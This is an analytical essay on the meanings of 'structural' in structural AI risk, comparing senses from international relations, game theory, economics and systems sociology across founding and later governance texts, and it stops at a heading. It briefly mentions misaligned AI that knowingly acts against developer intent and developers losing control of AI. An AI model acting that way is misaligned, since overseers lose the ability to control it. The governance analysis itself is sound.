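# What "structure" means in structural AI risk: the senses taken from international relations, game theory and economics

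## The task: deciding what "structural" means in a claim about AI risk

In writing on AI governance, a "structural" risk is a harm that comes from the situation in which people, firms and states use AI, rather than from a fault in one system or bad intent in one user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed this view in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) because analysts had until then sorted AI harms into accidents and misuse. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice to empty a bank account. The structural view adds cases in which AI changes people's incentives, or in which existing pressures lead people to use AI carelessly, so that harm can follow from competent and well-meant decisions.

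*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) took up the vocabulary within months, using it for harms that fit neither of the older categories. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), splits accidents into "mistakes", where the system does not know that its output will do harm, and "misalignment", where it knowingly acts against the developer's intent. It keeps structural risks as a separate area. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) applies the same four headings (misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural risks) to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

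A technology can change a whole situation partly because of its reach. Economists call a technology general-purpose when most industries adopt it, it keeps improving, and its users invent other things that build on it. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples, and many writers consider AI one too. Such a technology can change the incentives for many activities at once, including some that don't use it.

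The word "structural" comes from a much older argument in social science about structure and agency. Agency is what a particular person, firm or state chooses, and structure is the situation in which it chooses. If any one car leaves the motorway at rush hour, the traffic jam remains, so that driver's decisions explain very little of it. Writers on AI often use a single-actor test, calling a risk structural if it would stay about the same had one actor behaved differently.

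But social scientists never agreed on what the structure consists of. *A Theory of Structure* (Sewell, 1992) complains that sociologists use the word for hard, material conditions, while many anthropologists use it for culture, which sociologists regard as soft. Sewell also thought that the word lends weight to whatever it is applied to, and that it makes arrangements people maintain by their own conduct look as fixed as the girders of a building. *Four concepts of social structure* (Carrigan, 2014) discusses a 1989 paper by the sociologist Doug Porpora, which identified four prominent uses of the term, including stable patterns of mass behavior and systems of human relationships. The term had been ambiguous for at least thirty years when writers on AI borrowed it.

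### One release, five explanations

Suppose a developer has a new model that has not passed its safety tests, and a rival is days away from releasing its own. The developer releases its model anyway. A month later, thieves use the model to break into a bank. The thieves misused it, and the engineers let through a faulty safeguard, so the case involves both misuse and an accident. An analyst who writes that "the cause was structural" could mean any of five things.

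She may mean that nobody stood above the two developers with the power to stop the release. This is the sense used in international relations, where the usual source is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Scholars in that field call the condition anarchy, meaning only that no authority above states can enforce their agreements. States can still trade and keep treaties for decades under anarchy. Waltz wrote about states, and his sense fits the example badly if both developers are in one country, because its government could order either of them to wait. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the Trump administration became a gatekeeper for the American industry after Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 what its Claude Mythos model could do. The claim is much stronger if the rival is in China.

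Or she may mean that the payoffs favored haste. This is the sense used in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, for which John Nash is usually cited. Suppose each developer values the outcome at 3 if both wait and at 1 if both release, while a developer that releases alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Releasing then brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. Each developer therefore releases, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by waiting.

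Game theorists call that result an equilibrium: a combination of choices from which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Here a developer that alone switched back to waiting would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 if it alone stopped waiting. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and in this case both developers would be better off if both waited. This pattern is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios applied the term to the AI companies, writing that all might be safer if all slowed down, but that a company or country that slows alone risks defeat.

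A third possibility is that the rules were missing, because no law or shared standard obliged anyone to finish the tests. This sense comes from institutional economics and is usually attributed to Douglass North, who in 1990 described institutions as a society's formal and informal rules of the game, together with their enforcement. OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* contains a clause close to the example. The framework is the company's policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards, and in the update the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. If it did so, it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.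 Someone using North's approach would focus less on these promises than on the lack of a rule binding both OpenAI and its rival.

She may also mean the structure of the market. Economists of industrial organization, who usually cite Joe Bain, use "structure" to mean the number and size of the firms in a market and the barriers that keep new firms out. On this reading, a few firms controlled the market, customers had no safer firm to switch to, and the first firm to release could expect to keep much of the business.

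The last sense comes from the sociology of engineered systems, chiefly Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). The analyst using it would mean that the system was too tightly coupled to halt. Perhaps thousands of companies' programs switched to the new model automatically, and the failure reached the bank before anyone could withdraw the model. This reading concerns the system the model was deployed into, and would hold even if the developer had no rivals.

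These explanations can all be true of one event, but none of them implies another. Two hostile states under anarchy may still both do better by showing restraint. A monopolist has no competitors to race but can still run a system that fails faster than its operators can react. Real statements often combine several explanations without saying so. One example is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026. According to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, the signatories wrote that every company and every country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools it needed. The pressure on companies is a matter of payoffs, the pressure on countries also involves anarchy, and the lack of governance tools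 concerns institutions.

### What depends on the meaning

In practice, the meaning of "structural" matters most for the choice of remedy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, uses the word in two senses when interpreting the results. It first says that developers have structural reasons not to act on their responsibility, because a company that slows down to invest in safety pays for it while everyone benefits. This is a claim about payoffs, and the suggested remedies are regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency duties. The paper later traces "structural dynamics" to economies of scale in computing power and to self-reinforcing advantages. This is a claim about markets, and the suggested remedies are competition policy and labor protections.

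These remedies can work against each other. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes the leading American labs asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, a legal shield that would let them cooperate on security threats such as the theft of their models. Cooperation is a sensible answer to a prisoner's dilemma, but to someone worried about concentration, it looks like a license for incumbents to entrench themselves. The institute's proposal tries to address that concern by requiring labs that use the shield to publish capable versions of their models on a regular schedule. Conversely, breaking up a dominant lab adds competitors, which may make the problem worse if the problem is that labs are rewarded for haste.

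The meaning of "structural" also determines which harms are counted. *How are AI agents used?* describes the structural risks of AI agents as mostly theoretical, with none yet materialized. Three months later, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, described developers weakening their safety commitments as a structural consequence of competition. The two papers hardly disagree about the facts. The first is concerned with what might follow when companies replace human operators with agents on a large scale, while the second describes competition already under way.

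Estimates of structural risk also depend on the definition. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalog of risks from MIT, has separate entries for competitive dynamics, governance failure, and risks from many AI systems interacting. Saeri and colleagues used that catalog, and their panel put the chance of a catastrophe within five years (for instance, more than a million deaths) at 16.6% from competitive dynamics and 18.0% from the centralization of power, assuming that nobody adds new safeguards. Someone who means payoffs by "structural" would cite the first figure, while someone who means market concentration would cite the second. Neither figure deserves much weight as a forecast, because both are the beliefs of volunteers who rated their own specialties. The entries also overlap, so adding them up to get "the structural share" would be a mistake.

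How a company categorizes a harm can also determine who is expected to address it. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because these often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create. That is reasonable when the problem is a missing treaty, but less so when it is a tightly coupled product that the developer can redesign.

### How to read a claim

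The best place to start is the source's own definition, if there is one. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, warned that people were using the term for somewhat different ideas, and that nobody can say what proportion of AI risk is structural until the concept is defined. The post settles on a definition based on incentives. Other works are less clear. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) uses the word to cover power imbalances, flawed incentives and institutional failures. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) uses it more for cascades and feedback loops, and *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) cites Dafoe and North side by side for the idea that power, incentives and enforceability shape governance. When a work gives no definition or a mixed one, the remedy it proposes is usually the best clue to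 what it means by "structural".

The next question is whether the claim explains an outcome or a choice. "No lab can slow down alone" could be either. As a claim about what one company can choose, it is too strong. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training stage of its next flagship model by at least six weeks in November 2026. It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up, since Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original date. The commentary also quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, which warns that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors, so the pressure is real even if it does not dictate the choice. As a claim about the outcome, it is more plausible, because the pace at the frontier depends on what all the labs do.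 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took that view when he argued that voluntary measures fall short and asked for federal law.

After that, run the tests in order. There are seven for the five meanings, because anarchy and payoffs each need a second, narrower check.

| Order | Meaning | Question to put to the claim | Remedy if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anarchy | Does the harm depend on states having no authority above them? | Treaties with some means of enforcement |
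| 2 | Anarchy: distribution of power | Did AI change how capabilities divide among the great powers? | Restoring or managing the balance |
| 3 | Payoffs | Did the reward for the risky option overtake the reward for the safe one? | Liability, insurance, verified agreements |
| 4 | Payoffs: offense and defense | Did attacking become cheaper relative to defending? | Investment in defense, limits on weapons |
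| 5 | Rules | Was there no rule, norm or enforcer to forbid the conduct? | Legislation and standards |
| 6 | Market | Did a few firms, behind barriers to entry, make the harm likelier? | Competition policy |
| 7 | Coupling | Did the failure spread before anyone could step in? | Slower processes, buffers, a way to switch off |

The last step is to compare the verdicts. Suppose that in the bank case both developers are American and no law requires the tests. The case then fails the two checks on anarchy. It passes on rules, and it passes on payoffs if waiting would have left the developer worse off than releasing. Nothing in the case shows that attack gained on defense in general, and the market check can't be decided without facts about the other firms. The coupling test fails because the developer had a month in which to withdraw the model. The analyst can use the case to argue for liability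 or mandatory testing, but not for an arms-control treaty or, without more evidence, for breaking up the developer.

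## Reading the founding texts: what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure

In a 2019 article for the security-law site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that technologies often create risk by shaping "the environment and incentives (the 'structure' of a situation)", a brief definition that later writers on AI borrowed. They called their perspective structural because it dealt with what social scientists often call structure, and they contrasted it with the focus on agency in the usual talk of accidents and misuse. They did not say which social scientists they meant. Both were political scientists, Zwetsloot a doctoral student at Yale and Dafoe the director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and in the study of international politics the word usually brings Kenneth Waltz to mind. The article's text does not name him, but that proves little because Lawfare puts references in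 links rather than notes. The way they use the word is better evidence of whether they had him in mind.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write about the structure of a "situation". In Waltz's theory, structure belongs to the international system as a whole, so there is only one at a time, but a situation can be as small as a department. One of the article's main cases is Uber's self-driving unit, where engineers under pressure to impress a new chief executive had switched off an emergency brake. Those engineers had a boss above them and a government above the boss, so the structure that put pressure on them can't have been anarchy. "Incentives" describes the case much better. The article never defines "environment", which could mean almost anything.

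### The avalanche

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separated structure from agency by asking what could be changed to reduce a risk. Someone worried about misuse looks for a malicious person whose motives or access could be different, and someone worried about accidents looks for an engineer who could be more patient, competent or careful. In both cases, changing one agent could greatly reduce the chance of harm. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing one agent would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

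This is the single-actor test as its originators first stated it. They offered it as a starting assumption about many situations, not as a condition every structural risk must meet. The looser wording matters because the test's result depends heavily on the number of actors. Suppose each developer in a race independently has a 10% chance of releasing something disastrous. With twenty developers, the chance of at least one disaster is about 88%, and if one drops out it is still about 86%. With two developers, the chance is 19%, and if one drops out it falls to 10%. The larger race passes the test and the smaller one fails it, even if every developer in both faces the same temptation. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and her co-author use the avalanche image for essentially this reason, since many people could set off the slide and preventing it means stopping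 all of them. A rivalry between two great powers is therefore hard to fit to the test, unless one power would take more risks if the other held back.

The single-actor test also differs from equilibrium in game theory because it concerns whether one actor's changing course alone would make everyone else safer, not whether that actor would gain. In the two-developer race, each developer might lose by withdrawing even though its withdrawal would nearly halve the danger.

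The test also does not identify what the structure consists of. Anarchy persists when one state changes its policy, and a gap in the law persists when one firm behaves well, so both would pass the test. An analyst who shows that a different decision by one actor would not have helped has shown that the cause lay outside that actor, but she still has to say where.

### Effects in both directions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to ask how AI changes structures and how existing structures change what people do with AI. On the first question, they worried that AI could push even competent and well-meaning leaders into damaging or risky choices. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, where a state that fears AI could find its hidden missiles might strike early. They made a similar point about cyber operations. Many analysts expect AI to help attackers more than defenders there, which would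 add to the pressure on states to break into each other's networks first.

Outside security, Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention three harms and give a mechanism for each. AI may lead to monopolistic markets if it brings increasing returns to scale, which favor large firms. It may displace workers if it makes replacing labor with capital more attractive. And it may erode privacy if it makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell. In all three, AI changes what some activity costs or earns, and people respond. They apply the word "structural" to the mechanism and treat the monopolistic market as the resulting harm, whereas economists would call that market the structure.

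The other direction treats "existing political, social and economic structures" as causes of risk, including risks that look at first like accidents or misuse. That is the broadest phrase in the article and could cover almost any social arrangement, but the cases are narrower. One is Uber, and another is a remark by Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and American forces were at a disadvantage because their opponents operated at machine speed. In game-theoretic terms, Work was describing a best response, a choice that is best given what the other side has chosen. The railway system of 1914 is an exception, because its interlocking timetables resemble Perrow's tight coupling more than they resemble an incentive.

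### Five questions about a new technology

The article also lists five questions to ask about any technology. They are the closest it comes to a working method, and most of them concern payoffs.

| Question, in brief | Nearest meaning | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Does it make defensive actions hard to tell from offensive ones? | Payoffs: offense and defense | The question is about telling them apart, not about which is cheaper |
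| Does it create dual-use capabilities that spread easily? | Anarchy: distribution of power | This holds only if the capabilities shift power among states; if they reach criminals, the problem is misuse |
| Does it add uncertainty or misunderstanding? | Payoffs | What each player knows is part of a game, but uncertainty about the technology itself is not |
| Does it open trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance? | Payoffs | A missing rule may explain why the trade-off persists |
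| Does it make competition look more winner-take-all? | Payoffs | If one firm really does take the market, market structure changes too |

The first question clearly goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma. Jervis separated two matters: whether attack or defense has the advantage, and whether states can tell a neighbor preparing to defend itself from one preparing to attack. When they can't, a state that arms only for safety frightens its neighbors. The dilemma presupposes anarchy, since a state with a reliable protector would have less to fear, but technology changes the incentives states face.

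The question about winner-take-all competition is about how things *appear*. A leader who wrongly believes that the first country to build advanced AI will dominate the rest has the same reason to cut corners as one who is right. Waltz's structure doesn't depend on beliefs about it in this way. No question on the list is about whether there is an authority above the actors, or how many great powers there are. The second question comes closest to Waltz, but it seems to be about who gets hold of dangerous tools, and that danger can grow without any change in the ranking of states.

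### Anarchy and institutions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe bring in anarchy late in the article, when they discuss remedies. Within a country, they argue, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the pressures on firms through regulation and legal liability, and the main obstacle is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. Between countries the problem is harder, because there is no "overarching legitimate authority" to help implement even an ideal scheme. This is anarchy in the technical sense, although they don't use the word. In their account, it makes dangerous incentives harder to fix between countries than within them, but such incentives can arise without it, as they did for Uber's engineers.

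Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat institutions mostly as a remedy. They recommend building norms and institutions for AI, which they say requires a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and political means of punishing those who cross them. They describe "focusing on structure" as shifting people's behavior in a coordinated way, which is hard to square with Waltz's theory, in which states cannot coordinate their way out of the structure unless they create an authority above themselves. As precedents, they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Neither treaty put a government above its members or changed the number of great powers. If these are examples of dealing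 with a structural problem, then the structure must be something that states can change while anarchy stays in place.

### Eight "structural sources of risk"

Dafoe's 2019 slide deck *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* gives a broader list under the heading "Structural Sources of Risk": diffuse harms and benefits, high uncertainty, a fast-moving problem, irreversible achievements, unclear responsibility, dual-use and broadly available technology, a highly technical subject, and competitive incentives.

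Competitive incentives are a matter of payoffs. So are diffuse harms, because people who bear a small share of a harm have little reason to organize against it. Dual-use availability repeats one of the five questions. But AI being highly technical is not structure in any sense that writers on AI borrowed from other fields. It makes the subject hard for officials to understand, and would do so even if there were only one developer and one government. High uncertainty has the same problem if it means that nobody knows where the technology is going, rather than that two rivals are unsure of each other's plans. Unclear responsibility would count as a missing rule if it meant that the law doesn't assign liability, but the slide doesn't specify that, and a technology can blur responsibility under any rules.

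Dafoe lists the same eight items on an earlier slide in the deck, under the heading "Governance Properties of AI", to argue that governing AI will not be easy. He apparently reused a list of reasons why AI is hard to govern as a list of sources of structural risk, which explains the mixture. On another slide he notes that competition, especially between great powers over security, makes many of AI's political challenges worse. Slides are prompts for a talk, so the list deserves less weight than the article. But it suggests that in 2019 Dafoe could also use "structural" for whatever made the problem larger than a single bad actor or faulty system.

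### Dafoe's longer texts, 2018 to 2022

Six months before the article, Dafoe (2018) set out four sources of catastrophic risk in *AI Governance*, his research agenda for the field: entrenched totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI that does not share human values, and the erosion of values through competition. In the last of these, each actor must repeatedly choose between what it ultimately wants and what will keep it competitive. Dafoe described all four as negative externalities, the economist's term for harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. People do too much of a harmful thing when others bear part of the harm, and the textbook remedy is a rule that makes them pay for it. He therefore called the right institutions close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. Dafoe does not use the vocabulary of "structural risk" in this statement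 of the problem, but the reasoning about incentives is already there. The agenda also uses "market structure" in the economists' sense, warning of a global oligopoly.

The second text, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020), is an essay on how research in the field could do good. It describes structural risk as a "lens" alongside accident and misuse. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change without any one person or group being clearly at fault. He explains that a technology's effects may be diffuse, uncertain, delayed and "hard to contract over", meaning that the people affected can't easily write an agreement on who compensates whom, since they don't know in advance who will lose or how much. He adds that existing institutions are often badly suited to managing disruption and renegotiating arrangements. The 2019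 article presented institutions mainly as the remedy, but this essay also treats badly suited ones as part of the problem, which brings it closer to North's sense of structure.

On war, the same essay cites Robert Powell, Graham Allison and Jervis. Dafoe claims that technology can change the terms on which states strike bargains. Technology that makes one state rise quickly creates a commitment problem, because the rising state cannot credibly promise to honor today's bargain once it is stronger, and the declining state may prefer to fight now. If technology favors attack, war becomes more tempting and states fear attack more. A rising state changes the distribution of capabilities, which is part of Waltz's structure, but Dafoe explains the danger with bargaining theory, in terms of what each side expects to gain by waiting or by fighting.

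Dafoe comes nearest to Waltz in *AI Governance* (2022), a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He reports that scholars of international relations regard anarchy as the "enduring structural condition" of great powers. Under anarchy, he writes, everyone's last resort is force. He attributes the world's $2 trillion in annual military spending and its thousands of nuclear warheads to anarchy, and thinks it plausible that anarchy also explains weak cooperation on climate and pandemics. He does not conclude that a world government would be safe, since too much centralization could end in global totalitarianism.

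But where the chapter mentions "structural risk", citing the 2019 article, the phrase refers to a high-stakes race that pushes the parties to cut corners on safety. Dafoe extends this to any case in which something of value trades off against competitive advantage. Elsewhere he defines institutions, citing North, as the full range of "social structures" that shape behavior, and says information technologies concentrate the global "market structure". The chapter therefore applies the word to anarchy, competitive incentives, institutions and markets, and can be quoted in support of any of these senses.

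Dafoe uses the game-theoretic sense of structure to estimate how dangerous a race could become. He starts from the war of attrition, a game in which two sides keep raising the level of risk until one concedes, and reports the standard result that each side pays, on average, a third of what it expects the prize to be worth. The result is easiest to check in a closely related game, the all-pay auction, where both sides pay their bids and only the higher bidder wins. Suppose each bidder values the prize at an amount *v*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and knows only its own *v*. In equilibrium each bids *v*²/2. A bidder who bid *w*²/2 instead would win with probability *w* and expect a net gain of *vw* − *w*²/2, which is largest when *w* equals *v*. The average of *v*²/2 is 1/6 and the average value of the prize is 1/2, so the average payment is a third of the average value.

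Dafoe then supposes that a leader thinks winning the AI race would be about as good, compared with the present, as nuclear war would be bad. He concludes that such a leader should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. The number is illustrative, and it is an average rather than a maximum. In the auction above, a bidder who valued the prize at 1 would bid half of it. Dafoe expects real races to be worse than the model, because leaders may be overconfident, may care about honor, or may each believe that the other is the reckless one. The model assumes anarchy, since otherwise someone could stop the race, but the size of the prize sets the level of risk. If leaders came to think that second place was tolerable, the risk would fall even if anarchy and the number of great powers stayed the same. Dafoe's cooperative solution is to change the "rules of the game" through norms, treaties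 and institutions, so that racers take account of the risks they impose on others.

### Incentives or Waltz?

The case for a Waltzian reading rests partly on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's background. Both worked on international security, Dafoe had published a theory of technological competition in 2015, and the 2022 chapter's references include a forthcoming paper he co-wrote, "Anarchy as Architect". The idea that competition shapes competitors, whatever they intend, is also one of Waltz's themes, and the article shares his interest in how bad outcomes can arise without anyone wanting them. But the article's examples of such outcomes are climate change, segregation and war, and only war was Waltz's subject. The best-known model of segregation is by the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed that mild preferences about one's neighbors can divide a whole city.

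Zwetsloot's *Syllabus* (2018), a reading list on AI and international security from seven months before the article, shows the theory behind it more directly. For overall frameworks he assigned James Fearon's "Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy" and Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics*, and noted that both draw on game-theoretic ideas. He did not include Waltz among the frameworks. The strategic concepts that follow are bargaining, verification and enforcement, signaling, deterrence and assurance, the offense-defense balance, and norms and institutions, with several works by Schelling among the readings. Polarity has no heading, although the list includes an article by Michael Horowitz on AI and the balance of power. Zwetsloot therefore approached anarchy through writers who ask how the lack of an enforcer affects the choices of rational states, and who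 treat anarchy as one of the conditions that determine the payoffs.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and her co-author, defines structure by incentives and draws many of its points from a talk Zwetsloot gave. It is some evidence of what he thought later and supports the incentive reading, but the evidence is second-hand because the post does not separate his wording from theirs.

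The incentive reading has much more support in the texts than the other. It accounts for the 2019 definition, most of the five questions, the precedents of successful cooperation, and the way Dafoe calculates the danger of a race. Waltz's first element, anarchy, explains in these texts why some bad incentives between states are so hard to remove, but his account of how power is distributed among states contributes little. A writer who cites the 2019 article for the claim that international anarchy makes an AI risk structural is therefore relying on a single passage about regulation.

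The texts don't settle how far "structure" extends beyond incentives. They leave "environment" undefined. The 2019 slide allows for technical difficulty on its own, and the 2020 essay adds institutions that no longer fit. The texts also use the term differently. The 2019 article argues for a structural *perspective* that can be applied to any risk, including accidents and misuse, and uses the phrase "structural risks" only once, near the end. Dafoe's slides from the same year already use "Structural Risks from Artificial Intelligence" as a title, next to accidents and misuse. A reader who took the term from the slides could reasonably have concluded that it named a third category of harm.

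## Reading later definitions: where the boundary of structural risk moved

Later writers had to decide for themselves what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had left open, including whether "structural" names a way of looking at risks or a kind of risk. Four questions show where each of them drew the boundary:

- *What is the structure made of?* The usual answers are incentives, the way society is arranged, or interactions among people and machines.
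- *Must intent be absent?* Some writers call a harm structural even if somebody meant to cause it, while others rule that out.
- *Is there a condition on time?* A definition that requires slow harms leaves out sudden failures.
- *Is "structural" a lens or a category?* A lens fits any risk, while a category has members, which an analyst can count, rank or leave out of a plan.

### Does risk have a structural share?

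The incentive-based definition in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Sam Clarke and Whittlestone, sets no condition on time and doesn't exclude intentional harm. In one of their examples, researchers publish language models because publishing helps their reputations, and propagandists then use the models to mass-produce misinformation. The propagandists are misusing AI, but the pressure to publish is also a structural cause of the harm.

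Clarke and Whittlestone treat "structural" as a lens, and conclude that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI (the risk that it kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) is structural. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening. Better incentives alone would cut that to 6%, better testing alone would cut it to 5%, and both together would cut it to 3%. Incentives then seem to account for 4 points and testing for 5, but doing both removes only 7, because either remedy would prevent some of the same disasters. There is no single correct way to divide those disasters between the two causes. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures. In this example, better incentives would reduce it by 4 points and better testing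 by 5.

In a footnote, they do allow a writer to use "structural risk" as a category for risks where structural causes are especially important, provided she says so and accepts a vague boundary. They also turn the 2019 article's two directions of effect into two overlapping groups of risks. Where AI changes the incentives, the harm itself need not involve AI, as when AI speeds up risky biotechnology and a malicious group gets hold of the results. One of them later had doubts about the whole vocabulary, writing in the comments that it mostly added confusing abstraction. Harm comes from malice, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and it is unclear when a mixture is "mostly" incentives.

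In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher Krueger claimed that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, although they reject claims of that form. His claim is compatible with their definition if it means that incentives play a large part in most of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, but not if it means that some fraction of the risk is structural and the rest is something else.

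### Blame when nobody intends the harm

Krueger mainly objected to sorting every AI risk into accident or misuse. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and with no regard for the harm to others, which he considers the default for any technology with large side effects and no regulation. Calling the result an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, while calling it misuse suggests that someone meant harm. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he argues, but people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large gain for themselves. His category can include developers losing control of an AI system, which many people would call an accident.

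Rohin Shah, who later led the work on Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that the connotations are reversed when a company deploys a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggested to him that no particular person or organization had done wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point but worried that talk of accidents would make people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, described a case that fits neither of the usual labels, in which two countries use AI to try to win a war, each system does what its generals want, and the fighting kills everyone.

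Much of this disagreement comes from assuming that nobody is to blame for a harm nobody intended. A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists the finer categories that lawyers use: intent, a known side effect, recklessness (knowing there is a chance of harm), negligence (where the person should have known) and accident. A developer is reckless if it releases a model knowing it has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and negligent if it skips the test that would have revealed the danger. In both cases the developer is to blame, even though it didn't want the disaster and even if pressure from a competitor explains why it took the chance.

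### Feedback loops as structure

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) draws on the study of complex systems and extends the structure well beyond incentives. Kilian defines structural risks as dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider system of people, organizations and technology. Incentives are one of three drivers, alongside trust and power. Two of his three categories resemble Clarke and Whittlestone's groups, and the third is "deleterious feedback loops", in which effects strengthen their own causes. For example, companies hurry to stay ahead of competitors, and governments worried about national security put more money into AI, which makes the companies hurry more.

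A feedback loop can matter more than the pressure that started it. Suppose two labs would each cut four days of safety testing for their own reasons, and each also cuts some fraction of whatever its rival cuts. If the fraction is a half, each lab ends up cutting eight days, its own four plus half of the rival's eight. If it is nine-tenths, each cuts forty. If each lab matches its rival's cuts in full, both keep cutting until no testing is left. Kilian proposes studying such loops with simulations and scenario exercises, which seems sensible because the danger depends on how strongly each side reacts as well as on whether a loop exists.

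Kilian sets no condition on time or intent. One of his examples is someone using an AI system to design a bioweapon, which is plainly misuse. He counts it as structural because the AI system comes before the attack in the chain of causes. He concludes that most AI risks have "structural underpinnings", and reports that this framing has led some researchers to hold that most AI risks are inherently structural, citing Krueger and Clarke. Krueger did say something close to that about existential risk, but Clarke and Whittlestone said only that an analyst could look at any risk structurally, which is a much weaker claim.

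### Slow harms that nobody intends

Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 has a narrower definition, although Dafoe co-wrote the plan. Shah and colleagues say that structural risks cover harms that no human or AI intends, with causes spread over a long enough time that people could in principle counteract them. The lack of intent separates these risks from misuse and misalignment, and the longer timescale separates them from mistakes, in which a short run of outputs does harm while the surrounding situation stays roughly the same.

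They are much less strict about what the structure consists of, and include the way society is arranged "in a broad sense", complex interactions and individual human tendencies. Their examples include AI companions that distract people from more genuine pursuits, a gradual handover of political and economic decisions to AI, and the ethical problems that would arise if AI systems were conscious. Those ethical problems would exist whatever incentives anyone faced. The examples don't include a race between developers, though the plan elsewhere names incentives as a driver of structural risk.

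The plan's summary defines structural risks differently, as harms that arise among several people, organizations or AI systems, and that a change in one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. This is the single-actor test, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe applied it to a *risk* and Shah and colleagues apply it to a *harm*. In the earlier race among twenty developers, removing any one of them barely lowers the overall chance of a disaster, so the risk counts as structural. But once one developer's misaligned model has caused a disaster, aligning that model would have prevented it, so the harm does not count as structural. Read literally, the summary excludes most disasters that begin with a single system, however strong the pressures behind them. Shah and colleagues may not have meant to go so far, since they also say that their risk areas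 overlap and are not a categorization.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also leave structural risks out of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. They limit the audits to risks that an auditor can link directly to something a company did or failed to do. Structural risks, which they describe as arising from the way AI reshapes the systems, incentives and environments around it, are "not a design target". They mention people losing skills because they rely on AI, economic transformation, and a society that suffers more from power cuts because it uses AI so heavily. They don't oppose auditing for such risks, and they say transparency requirements for companies might help.

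They also compared their list of risks with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier systems or caused no very significant harm. This is decent evidence that the list suits harms that happen on a particular day, but little evidence that it suits structural risks, because a database of incidents is unlikely to have an entry for a skill that fades over ten years.

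The two documents draw the boundary in different places. Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence on AI in the scope of audits, under the heading "emergent social phenomena", while Shah and colleagues list the distractions of AI companions among the structural risks they set aside. Brundage and colleagues also describe a "structural conflict of interest" at companies that must judge whether their own products are too risky to release while competing on speed and market position. Reducing that conflict is one of their main reasons for having audits. In the terms of the 2019 article, they leave out AI's effects on structure but keep one important effect of structure on AI.

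### "Systemic" as a rival label

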